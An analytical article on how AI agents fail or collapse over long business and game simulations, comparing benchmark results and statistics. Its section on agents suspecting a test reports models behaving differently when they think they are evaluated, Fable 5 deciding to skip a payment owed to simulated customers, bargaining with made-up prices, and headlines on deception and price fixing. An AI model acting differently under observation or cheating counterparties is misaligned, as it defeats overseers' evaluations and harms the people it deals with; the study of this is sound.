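Around message 1,000 the agent started to tell a story about itself in the third person. In the story, it listlessly checked its inbox, reread an e-mail and this time noticed the date. The e-mail had been sent after the attempt to fill the machine, so the goods had arrived later than the agent had assumed. It told the second agent to try again, the restocking worked, and it made some sales.

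The business could have been saved at any point, but the agent went more than 800 messages, over 40% of the run, without checking the fact that mattered. The agent recovered when it looked again at an old piece of evidence, which it seems to have come across by accident. In the two-state model, the chance of leaving the confused state was above zero but very small. Backlund and Petersson wrote that agents rarely recovered, but they did not report how often.

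### Did full context windows cause the collapses?

Backlund and Petersson argued against the idea that the agents failed because their context windows filled up. For each model, they compared the day when sales stopped with the day when the window reached its 30,000-token limit, both averaged over the model's runs.

| Model | Sales stop (day) | Window full (day) | Difference (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
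| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

The researchers argued that long inputs alone did not explain the decline, because performance would then have dropped while the context window was still filling. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full, and the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. The models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens, so the 30,000-token window was well within their technical limits.

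Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling, on average, long before their context windows were full, so a full window can't explain every failure.

The correlation itself is much weaker evidence. With nine points, a measured value of 0.167 is compatible with true values from about −0.56 to 0.75. The low value also depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, since the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Even that would not show that full windows cause collapses, because an agent that uses more messages per simulated day both fills its window and reaches any message-related trouble on an earlier date. Averages over five runs also hide the order of events within each run. A better test would record whether each run's first false belief came before or after its window filled.

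The timing argument also addresses only one of two ways that limited context can hurt an agent. A model may handle long text badly, which should show while the context window is filling. Once the window is full, the agent can also lose a supplier's address or the record of an order, and that loss could cause problems weeks later. Sonnet's 51 days are evidence against the first problem but are compatible with the second, especially since the models rarely reread their notes.

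Backlund and Petersson also varied the size of the context window for GPT-4o mini. The agent did worse with 30,000 tokens than with 10,000, and worse again with 60,000, although its performance declined over time even with the smallest window. These results suggest that longer inputs did some harm, and are evidence against lost information being the main problem for that model. Dropping old text may even have helped by removing the agent's earlier mistakes from its input. However, the experiment covered only one weak model, and its results varied widely from run to run.

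Later experiments on other tasks give mixed evidence on whether more context hurts agents. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine mostly small or older models artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances over up to 32 steps. Long tasks were hard because of the number of steps. Each doubling of that number reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history in context, and by half with a shortened history. But *LOCA-bench* (2026) found that agents with more text in context made errors rarely seen with short contexts, such as ending a task too early. In one case an agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop with more than 200, found no match and concluded that none existed. Haiku made a similar mistake when it checked its stock only once.

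*Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined a larger sample of 914 failed runs by coding agents and found a collapse in 63.7% of the longest quarter of runs, compared with 21.7% of the shortest quarter. The length of the runs may have caused the collapses, but an agent that keeps repeating itself without making progress also takes longer to finish, so this sample does not settle the direction of cause either. Length made no difference among failures in which the agent had nearly correct code and then spoiled it.

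Backlund now gives context a larger role than the paper did. He told Latent Space that very full context windows "crashed the models, sort of", and called this almost the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench. He added that AI companies were not yet training models for long contexts. He was recalling this sixteen months later and gave no new measurements. The paper's data fit a more modest account in which the misread delivery date started many of the collapses, and the contents of the context, including the agent's own mistaken messages, helped keep them going.

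## Average and worst results of newer models in the vending simulations

In the first vending-machine study, Backlund and Petersson found that every model had runs that went off course. Andon Labs kept testing new models in the same simulation until November 2025, then switched to Vending-Bench 2. The final table for the old simulation lists each model's average and worst run, so it is the clearest evidence on whether newer models no longer have bad runs or have only improved their good ones.

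### The last results of the original test

If only the good runs improve, the worst run shrinks as a share of the average. If the bad runs disappear, the share rises towards 100%. Andon Labs' final table gives these shares, roughly in order of the models' release:

| Model | Worst run as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% |
| o3 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% |
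| GPT-5 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% |

The worst run's result, as a share of the mean, is four times as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the worst result improved by a factor four times as large as the mean did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest ratio of worst run to mean in the table, but its mean was low because its results were mediocre in every run. The starting money also raises this ratio for weak models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 of the original $500, which was 21% of its mean. For a model that averaged $500, the same result would have been 95% of the mean. The ratio is therefore informative only for models that usually make a good profit.

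Luck also strongly affects the lowest of a few results. If results follow a bell curve, the worst of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. A share of 86% then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12% of the mean, and a share of 60% to about 34%. But a model with a standard deviation of 34% could easily show a share anywhere between 40% and 80% in any five runs. Chance could therefore explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower share than Claude Opus 4, which came out four months earlier. The gap between 21% and 86% is much harder to explain by chance, although the 21% depends on the one Sonnet run that sold nothing.

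The worst run need not have been a collapse either, since the old test's message limit left some runs with fewer days to sell.

### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

In Vending-Bench 2, every run lasts one simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Andon Labs reports that a full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, compared with at most 2,000 before, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens per run.

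The business is also harder to run. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the offer after the agent accepts it, and even honest suppliers bargain. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can close, and unhappy customers can ask for expensive refunds at any time. Andon Labs based these complications on its experience with real vending machines. But it also gives the agent better tools for taking notes and setting reminders, and tells it in its instructions exactly how it will be scored.

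Only the money in the bank at the end of the year counts, so unsold goods no longer add to the score.

The consequences of doing nothing have also changed. The machine still costs $2 a day, or $730 over a year, which is more than the $500 the agent starts with. An agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and the simulation ends once the agent has failed to pay for more than ten days in a row. An early collapse therefore leads to bankruptcy. But an agent that has $6,000 in the bank on day 200 and never sells anything again still finishes the year with about $5,670, so a late collapse can barely affect the final balance.

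It would help to see the balance of each run over time, because Andon Labs' chart averages the curves of all runs of a model. If one run in five stopped trading on day 200, the average would keep rising at about four-fifths of its previous rate, and a reader could mistake the slowdown for a seasonal drop in sales.

### How bad could the worst run have been?

The new leaderboard shows each model's average final balance with an unlabeled ± figure, but no longer lists its worst run. On 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515 ± $1,074, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094.

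The ± could be either the standard deviation of the runs or the standard error of their mean. With five runs, a standard error of $1,074 would imply a standard deviation of $2,402. For Opus 5, the standard deviation would be either $2,094 or $4,682, which is 19% or 42% of its mean, respectively.

Either reading sets a limit on how bad the worst run can have been. Suppose one of five runs ended an amount d below the mean. The other four must together make up that amount, and the spread is smallest if each of them lies d/4 above the mean. The squared distances then add up to d² + 4(d/4)² = 1.25d². Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.56d, and dividing that by the square root of five gives a standard error of d/4. No run can therefore lie more than four standard errors, or about 1.79 standard deviations, below the mean. Applied to the ten leading models,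 this gives the following lowest possible results:

| Model | Mean | ± | Lowest possible run if ± is a standard deviation | Lowest possible run if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | $13,593 | $11,219 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | $7,436 | $2,806 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | $8,824 | $6,213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | $7,226 | $4,267 |
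| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | $6,178 | $2,631 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | $6,375 | $3,978 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | $6,756 | $5,016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | $5,572 | $2,550 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | $5,116 | $2,140 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | $6,676 | $5,851 |

If the ± marks a 95% confidence interval instead, the runs lie closer together and the limits are higher still.

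So none of these models went bankrupt in any of its scored runs, and none ended a run with less than four times its starting money. The leaderboard lists five runs per model, but Andon Labs reports six in its post on the September releases. With six runs the limits drop, because a single run can be as far as five standard errors below the mean, but the lowest limit, for Opus 5, would still be about $710.

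These limits rule out an early collapse, but not an agent that traded well for eight months and then stopped. Andon Labs reports, however, that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of decline. As the calculation of sample sizes showed, five runs without a collapse are also consistent with a high collapse rate. Pooling all fifty runs in the table would not fix this, because a model with several bankruptcies would have had too low an average to make the top ten of a list of 63.

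Models with higher averages do not always have a smaller spread. As a share of the mean, the ± figure falls from 18% for GPT-5.5 to 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7% for GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Opus, it falls from 17% for version 4.6 to 11% for 4.7, then rises to 19% for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Terra has the smallest figure, 5%, but earned less than half as much as Astra.

These comparisons are valid whatever quantity the ± stands for, as long as it is the same for every model. But five runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. With so few runs, one model's estimate must be about three times another's for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The decline among OpenAI's models and the difference between Astra and Opus 5 are both smaller than that.

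### Two kinds of average

Users of the leaderboard can choose the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, or the geometric mean. The geometric mean of five balances is the fifth root of their product.

Suppose a model ends four runs with $10,000 and one with $100. The arithmetic mean is $8,020. The geometric mean is

(10,000⁴ × 100)^(1/5) ≈ $3,980

A model that made $3,980 in every run would have the same geometric mean. A collapse lowers this mean sharply because it depends on the ratios between runs. The bad run is a hundred times smaller than the others, which lowers the mean by the same factor that a hundredfold gain in another run would raise it.

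The geometric mean suits an owner who reinvests everything. In the example, $500 grows twentyfold in four of the five years and shrinks to a fifth in the other. An owner who could reinvest the whole sum each year would end up with as much as if it had grown about eightfold every year. One vending machine has too few customers for an owner to reinvest that much. An owner of many independent machines would care more about the arithmetic mean, since profits from the good machines would cover the loss on the failed one.

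The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small differences in a failed run's final balance. If the failed run had ended with $1 instead of $100, the geometric mean would have fallen from $3,980 to $1,585, although the business failed either way. A balance of zero would make the geometric mean zero, however well the other four runs went. A ranking by geometric mean therefore depends on how the tester treats bankrupt runs.

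The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means also indicates how much the runs vary. For Opus 5, the geometric mean should be about 1% below the arithmetic mean if the ± figure is a standard deviation, and about 7% below if it is a standard error.

### Newer models that earned less

Several models did worse than would be expected from their release dates. For some of them, the published numbers show whether the cause was rare collapses or consistently weak performance.

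Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged $35. If a balance cannot fall below zero, no run can have ended with more than $175 if there were five runs, or $210 if there were six. Every run therefore lost more than half of its starting money, so the low average did not come from a few collapses among otherwise good runs.

It could have failed by doing nothing or by trading badly. GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, traded badly. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* (2026), Andon Labs blamed that model's weak results mainly on too much trust in its suppliers. In one run it paid a supplier before settling what it was ordering, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6, which leaves little room for profit in a vending machine. An agent can go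 bankrupt this way even if it tracks its stock and calendar perfectly.

Grok 4.3's successors soon did much better. Andon Labs measured $3,887 for Grok 4.5, $9,047 for Grok 4.6 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, $1,947 less than Opus 5, but the difference may be due to chance. If the ± value for Opus 5 is a standard error, the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in Opus 5's mean alone. If it is a standard deviation and Opus 5.5 varied about as much, the difference is about 1.5 times its standard error, and a difference that large arises by chance fairly often.

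Opus 5.5 shows little sign of having collapsed. Andon Labs quotes an e-mail from day 200 of one run in which the agent was still bargaining hard with a new supplier, using prices it had made up. In four games where three models ran competing machines at the same location, Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. Their solo averages were also close, so Opus 5.5's does not look like the result of one disastrous run.

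The most puzzling results come from Claude Fable, the series that Anthropic recommends for the hardest technical work. Andon Labs tested the first of these models in June 2026, and its post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the result as an underperformance. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* adds that the model scored below Claude Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The scores at these levels were close together, which suggests a steady weakness, because rare collapses would probably have lowered the scores at some levels more than at others.

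Its successor, Fable 5.1, averaged $5,422, less than half of what Opus 5 made. The model could, for example, have made about $5,400 in every run, or matched Opus 5 in half of its runs and gone bankrupt in the others. The average doesn't show which happened, but Fable 5's clustered scores make consistent results somewhat more likely.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. It finished its year in business with $9,628, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short Chinese report that retells a post by Andon Labs. That put it twelfth on a leaderboard that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now led with $16,484.

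The rank makes the result look worse than it was. On the leaderboard of 23 September, the same score would have come fourth, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also 78% higher than Fable 5.1's score and slightly higher than Opus 5.5's. The model ranked lower mainly because other companies' models had improved in the meantime.

Caution and poor bargaining seem to have held it back. According to 新智元, the model placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it paid 40% more than others for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things. Overpaying like this costs a lot of money over a year, even without any breakdown. On a can that costs $1.00 and sells for $2.50, paying 40% more reduces the profit from $1.50 to $1.10, or by 27%.

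General weakness is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's vending results. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rates the model above Opus 5.5 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but barely better for everyday ones. Running a vending machine is a long task made up of simple steps, so it may not reward the abilities in which Fable 5.2 is ahead.

### Agents that suspect a test

Fable 5.2 also suspected all year that it was taking a test. According to 新智元, it interpreted a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and doubted that its trading partners were real. It also recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a sensitivity to price.

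The suspicion was correct. The simulation does contain dishonest suppliers, suppliers that close and customers who demand refunds, all of which Andon Labs describes publicly. The agent's instructions also state that its performance "will be evaluated after a year". A model with information about the test in its training data could recognise it from little more than these details.

It is less clear that the suspicion lowered the score. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to the model's reluctance to take risks. An agent that treats a supplier as a trap may order less from it, which would explain the small orders. But knowing how the simulation calculates sales should help an agent set its prices, and expecting suppliers to cheat should protect it from the mistakes GPT-5.1 made.

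Believing that it is in a simulation can also make an agent less careful. In June, Fable 5 reasoned in one run that it could skip a payment owed to customers because they were only part of the simulation. Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 both recognised the simulation and scored below the best models, but the belief seems to have made Fable 5 less careful and Fable 5.2 too cautious.

Figures from Anthropic's own audits don't show a simple relationship with earnings either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a procedure in which an investigator inspects a model's internal states and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The next table lists these results beside the vending scores. Anthropic gave the audit figures for its Mythos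 models, so the vending scores in those rows are for the Fable models of the same version.

| Audited model | Transcripts in which suspicion of a test shaped a choice | Vending-Bench 2 mean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | $11,182 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | $5,422 (Fable 5.1) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | $9,235 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | $9,628 (Fable 5.2) |

Of the four models, the one that suspected tests least often earned the most, but the one that suspected them most often came second. That is too few models to establish a trend, and the audits used situations other than the vending simulations. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often models suspect a test while hardly estimating how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changes their behaviour.

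*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did measure a change in behaviour, though outside business simulations. peralice gave models a programming task with a tempting shortcut and counted how often they took it. When peralice added a sentence to the start of the instructions telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, the rate for Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, but the rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

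Whether a model suspects it is being tested can affect the spread between runs as well as the average. On a set of 50 programming tasks, Snorkel AI (2026), a company that builds tests for AI models, found signs that Fable 5 recognised a benchmark in 49% of its attempts, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and suspects one in only half of its runs, its results fall into two groups. A tester would then see a large spread that wasn't caused by the model losing track of the task. In a vending run of several thousand messages, the agent has so many chances to become suspicious that it may do so in every run. The spread would then stay small, but every run would show how the agent behaves when it suspects a test, and it might behave differently in a real shop.

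One could measure the effect in the vending simulation by changing the names, products and wording that agents know from the paper and comparing these runs with ordinary ones. An agent that had only been cautious should place larger orders in the changed runs. If it still paid 40% too much, the cause would be its poor bargaining.

### Did the worst run rise more than the average?

In the original test, the worst run's result rose four times as much as the mean between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. The factor is 2.8 starting from o3 and 1.4 starting from Claude Opus 4. Much of the gain therefore came from eliminating runs in which the agent hardly traded. Once those are gone, the worst result as a share of the mean has little room to rise.

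The worst runs in Vending-Bench 2 have to be estimated from the ± figures. The estimates in the table below are again based on an assumed bell curve, which puts the worst of five runs 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. They are given as ranges because the ± could be a standard deviation or a standard error. The lower figure applies if it is a standard error.

| Model | Mean | Estimated worst of five runs |
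|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $4,500 to $6,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $5,700 to $8,700 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $4,000 to $6,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $12,700 to $14,300 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the mean rose by 39% and the estimated worst run by 29% to 36%, so the bad runs improved slightly less than the average. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the mean doubled and the estimated worst run grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2. Neither comparison is firm, because five runs give a poor measure of spread. The new test provides some evidence that OpenAI's models became more consistent, but none that Anthropic's did.

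The increase in dollars is more certain. Even if the ± is a standard error, the worst of Astra's five runs made at least $11,219, slightly more than the average run of Opus 5, the next-best model on that leaderboard. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's average. Most of the gap between Astra's average and that estimate therefore remains even in Astra's best runs.

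## Long game runs and other business simulations

None of the ten leading models on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard went bankrupt in a scored run. In other business simulations published in 2026, some of the same models did go bankrupt, often in one run but not another. One likely reason is that these simulations leave less room for mistakes. An idle vending agent can stay solvent on its starting money for months, but a company with a payroll or a large stock order can run out of money within weeks.

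### A start-up with rising wages and dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for one year. The agent starts with $200,000 and eight employees, whom it cannot dismiss. It chooses contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them and moves the clock forward. Only contracts finished on time bring in money, and a missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward.

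The effects of early choices accumulate. Each completed contract builds trust with the client, which reduces the work on that client's later contracts by up to half. Each contract also raises the pay of every employee who worked on it by about 1%. If these raises compound, an employee's pay doubles after 70 contracts. An agent that assigns everyone to every small job therefore permanently raises its costs, and an agent that spreads its work over many clients never earns the reduction in workload. The results of the better and worse models diverged after about 60 simulated days.

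About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer attractive rewards, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent can recognise these clients only from its record of failures. The scaffold keeps just the latest 20 turns in context, so the agent will forget which clients to avoid unless it writes their names in its notes, which the scaffold includes in every prompt.

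Each model had three runs, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's pseudo-random draws. The bankruptcy counts in the paper differ from those on the project page of He and colleagues, which also gives the average final funds:

| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies (paper) | Bankruptcies (project page) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
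| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.00 million | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $409,000 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $203,000 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $138,000 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $104,000 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | $91,000 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66,000 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
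| GPT-5.4 Nano | $39,000 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $25,000 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Some of these averages don't match any actual run. Two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's three runs went bankrupt. If those count as zero, the third ended with about $312,000, a good profit, even though the average suggests a loss of about half its money. On the same assumption, Kimi-K2.5's two surviving runs averaged about $614,000. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which never went bankrupt, made only $750,000 in one market, so it must have averaged about $1.53 million in the other two.

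He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to a failure to detect dishonest clients. But 47% doesn't match any whole number of runs out of 14, the total in the paper, or out of 10, the total on the project page. The figure may instead be a share of missed deadlines, which they also sorted by cause. Dishonest clients caused the most missed deadlines, followed by poor staffing, although the agent could look up exactly how fast each employee worked.

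### Notes that the agent did not follow

He et al. call note-taking the strongest predictor of success. The three best models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, and most of the others wrote fewer than one. But Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns, more than GLM-5, and earned less than a tenth as much as GLM-5 did. In one run it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a contract could be finished in time, and a rule to work on one contract at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. On average it had seven contracts open at once.

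Grok 4.20 also failed to act on information it had. It correctly wrote in its notes that the money would run out within a month. With enough money left for six days, it accepted a contract from a client for whom it had never completed one successfully. Opus 4.6 had listed the dishonest clients by about turn 25, but in August of its $750,000 run it accepted work from one of them.

Gemini 3 Flash hardly took notes. It repeated the same four commands every turn and accepted 12 dishonest contracts in a run, all of which failed. It never went bankrupt, because it finished enough honest contracts to cover the losses. A link between notes and profit across 12 models therefore doesn't show that notes caused the profit, since a stronger model may both take better notes and choose better contracts.

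He and colleagues also varied the number of turns kept in context, with three runs per setting. GPT-5.4 Mini's average rose by 123% when the scaffold kept 30 turns instead of 20, then fell again when it kept more. For a model that goes bankrupt in one or two runs out of three, avoiding one bankruptcy could produce a gain of that size.

### Repeated runs in the same market

Because each YC-Bench run of a model used a different seed, a poor result could come from a difficult market or from poor decisions. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) used the same seed for all runs. Its agents manage a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million, and a run ends as soon as the cash falls below zero. The simulation draws random numbers separately for its different parts, so market research, for example, always uncovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever the agent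 does elsewhere.

The results still varied widely. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and nine of the 16 models went bankrupt in some runs but not in others. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Those two bankruptcies came within about 12 days of each other, judging by the published mean and standard deviation of its survival times. The agent may have made the same mistake in both runs, or been unprepared for the same change in the market. Claude Fable 5 had the best single result, $12.6 million, but also went bankrupt once, on day 385.

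Chen and colleagues rank the models by their best run, so GPT-5.6 Sol comes second despite its two bankruptcies. The three models that never went bankrupt, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, finished every run with at most 37% of their starting money. After the researchers searched for its best settings, a simple program with fixed prices and a few spending rules made $15.8 million, more than any agent.

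In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran each of 18 models five times in a single fixed market. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested. The agent has ¥100,000 and a year to run up to four online shops. Fixed formulas determine what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept. A language model puts the suppliers' decisions into words, so if an agent repeats the same actions, only that wording can vary.

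Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. If a model never went bankrupt, its best run typically ended with 2.76 times as much money as its worst. Of these models, Qwen3.7-Max varied the most, with five results ranging from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790.

Fan and colleagues attribute differences in outcome to the agent's policy "rather than to chance". This is reasonable when comparing two models, but two runs of one model in the same market must differ mostly because of random token sampling.

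### Bankruptcy without a meltdown

The bankruptcies in E-Commerce Bench look different from the first Vending-Bench collapses, many of which began with a misread delivery date. Revenue in E-Commerce Bench stays in escrow for nine days before the agent can withdraw it, and a run ends after ten mornings in a row with a negative bank balance. Two GPT-5.5 runs ended on day 17 without a sale. In one, the agent had spent nearly all of its ¥100,000 by the afternoon of 3 January. A few bad decisions were enough to bankrupt it, long before its context could have filled up or its notes become outdated.

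Other bankruptcies developed slowly. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus opened four shops on the first day and spent three-fifths of its money on stock. It sold only 1,428 items in 130 days but kept buying, and placed half of its orders with fraudulent suppliers. Its bank balance turned negative in May, and it closed three shops one day before the ten-day limit, too late to raise enough cash.

Some of the negative bank balances were easy to avoid. Agents had a negative balance on 177 mornings across all runs, and on 66 of those mornings their sales platform account held enough money to cover the gap, but they had not transferred it. No tool showed the number of consecutive negative mornings, so agents had to keep count themselves. Yet only 2.1% of all tool calls used the note store, and about a third of the catalogue and supplier searches repeated an earlier search from the same run.

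The bank balance reached its lowest point in January in 49 of the 90 runs. Profits grew more slowly after the first quarter, but Fan and colleagues found no general collapse late in the year. Much of the risk in this simulation came at the start, because the agent had to buy stock before it had any income. An agent that survives the first month may be safer afterwards because it has more money, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

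### Newer models and their worst runs

E-Commerce Bench includes several generations of the same model families. The last column of this table gives an estimated average for the runs that did not go bankrupt, assuming that bankrupt runs ended with zero. That assumption is probably close to correct, since Qwen3.5-Plus went bankrupt in four of its five runs and averaged only ¥1,100.

| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Bankruptcies | Average of the other runs |
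|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ¥258,000 | ¥266,000 | 2 of 5 | ¥430,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | ¥111,000 | 0 of 5 | ¥259,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | ¥231,000 | 0 of 5 | ¥498,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | ¥689,000 | 2 of 5 | ¥1,170,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | ¥314,000 | 0 of 5 | ¥1,431,000 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have the same average, but version 4.7 had no bankruptcies and earned less than the successful runs of version 4.6. It placed fewer orders and kept a larger cash reserve, which may have made it safer but limited its growth. Version 4.8 nearly doubled the average, also without a bankruptcy, although its runs varied as much relative to their average as those of version 4.7.

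The average for OpenAI's models doubled from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Avoiding bankruptcy accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gain, since GPT-5.5's three successful runs had already averaged about ¥1.17 million. If these figures are typical, the worst runs improved far more than the good ones. But with so few runs, the drop from two bankruptcies to none could easily be due to chance.

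The improvement also failed to carry over to the software company:

| Model | YC-Bench | E-Commerce Bench | CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

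Eleven models took both E-Commerce Bench and CEO-Bench, though E-Commerce Bench used a preview version of one of them. They went bankrupt in 2 of 60 E-Commerce Bench runs and 15 of 33 CEO-Bench runs, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. A model's collapse rate in one simulation therefore does not carry over to another. In CEO-Bench, competitors keep raising customers' expectations and spending on product quality can take weeks to pay off, so a plan that looks sound can fail months later.

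### Pokémon runs

The best-known long runs of AI agents are public livestreams of Pokémon, a children's role-playing game in which the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and finishes by defeating a series of champions. Losing a battle only sends the player back to a safe place, so mistakes delay an agent but almost never end the game, and an agent can be stuck for days and still win.

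Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two complete runs of Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, started the first in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it took 813 hours. The second took 406.5 hours, even though the agent also went through a difficult optional dungeon. Zhang kept changing the scaffold during the first run but left it fixed for the second, which also used a newer version of the model. The second run was faster because of a better scaffold, a newer model and luck in unknown proportions, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much runs of the same agent vary.

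The report also describes periods of worse play, which it calls "panic". When the agent's creatures were low on health, its reasoning kept returning to the need to heal them or escape. During these episodes it sometimes stopped using its pathfinding tool, even though the tool would have helped it get out. Viewers of the stream learned to recognise them. In the model with a working and a confused state, panic is a period in the confused state from which the agent eventually recovers.

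Claude models played Pokémon Red on a separate stream. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent days wandering around Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the game. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* reported in 2025 that it still had not finished. Later versions got further, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the champions. The post *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed the game in 2026. Anthropic then presented a run by Claude Fable 5 that relied only on images of the screen.

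This progress is real, but the scaffold also changed between runs. According to the blog post *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, the stream's scaffold included a knowledge base, a second Claude that checked it, and tools for controlling the game, and two more tools had been added by the time Opus 4.7 won. A commenter on *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* points out that Opus 4.7 could also queue more button presses per turn. These changes make its lower step count hard to compare with those of earlier runs. The same commenter noticed that Opus 4.7 wasted time travelling between unfinished tasks in different parts of the game.

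Other Pokémon projects help their models even more, according to *claude plays pokemon opus 4 5 follow up*. Scaffolds can have a large effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced their simple scaffold with Claude Code for Fable 5 and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol, both agents acted less often per simulated day and did worse.

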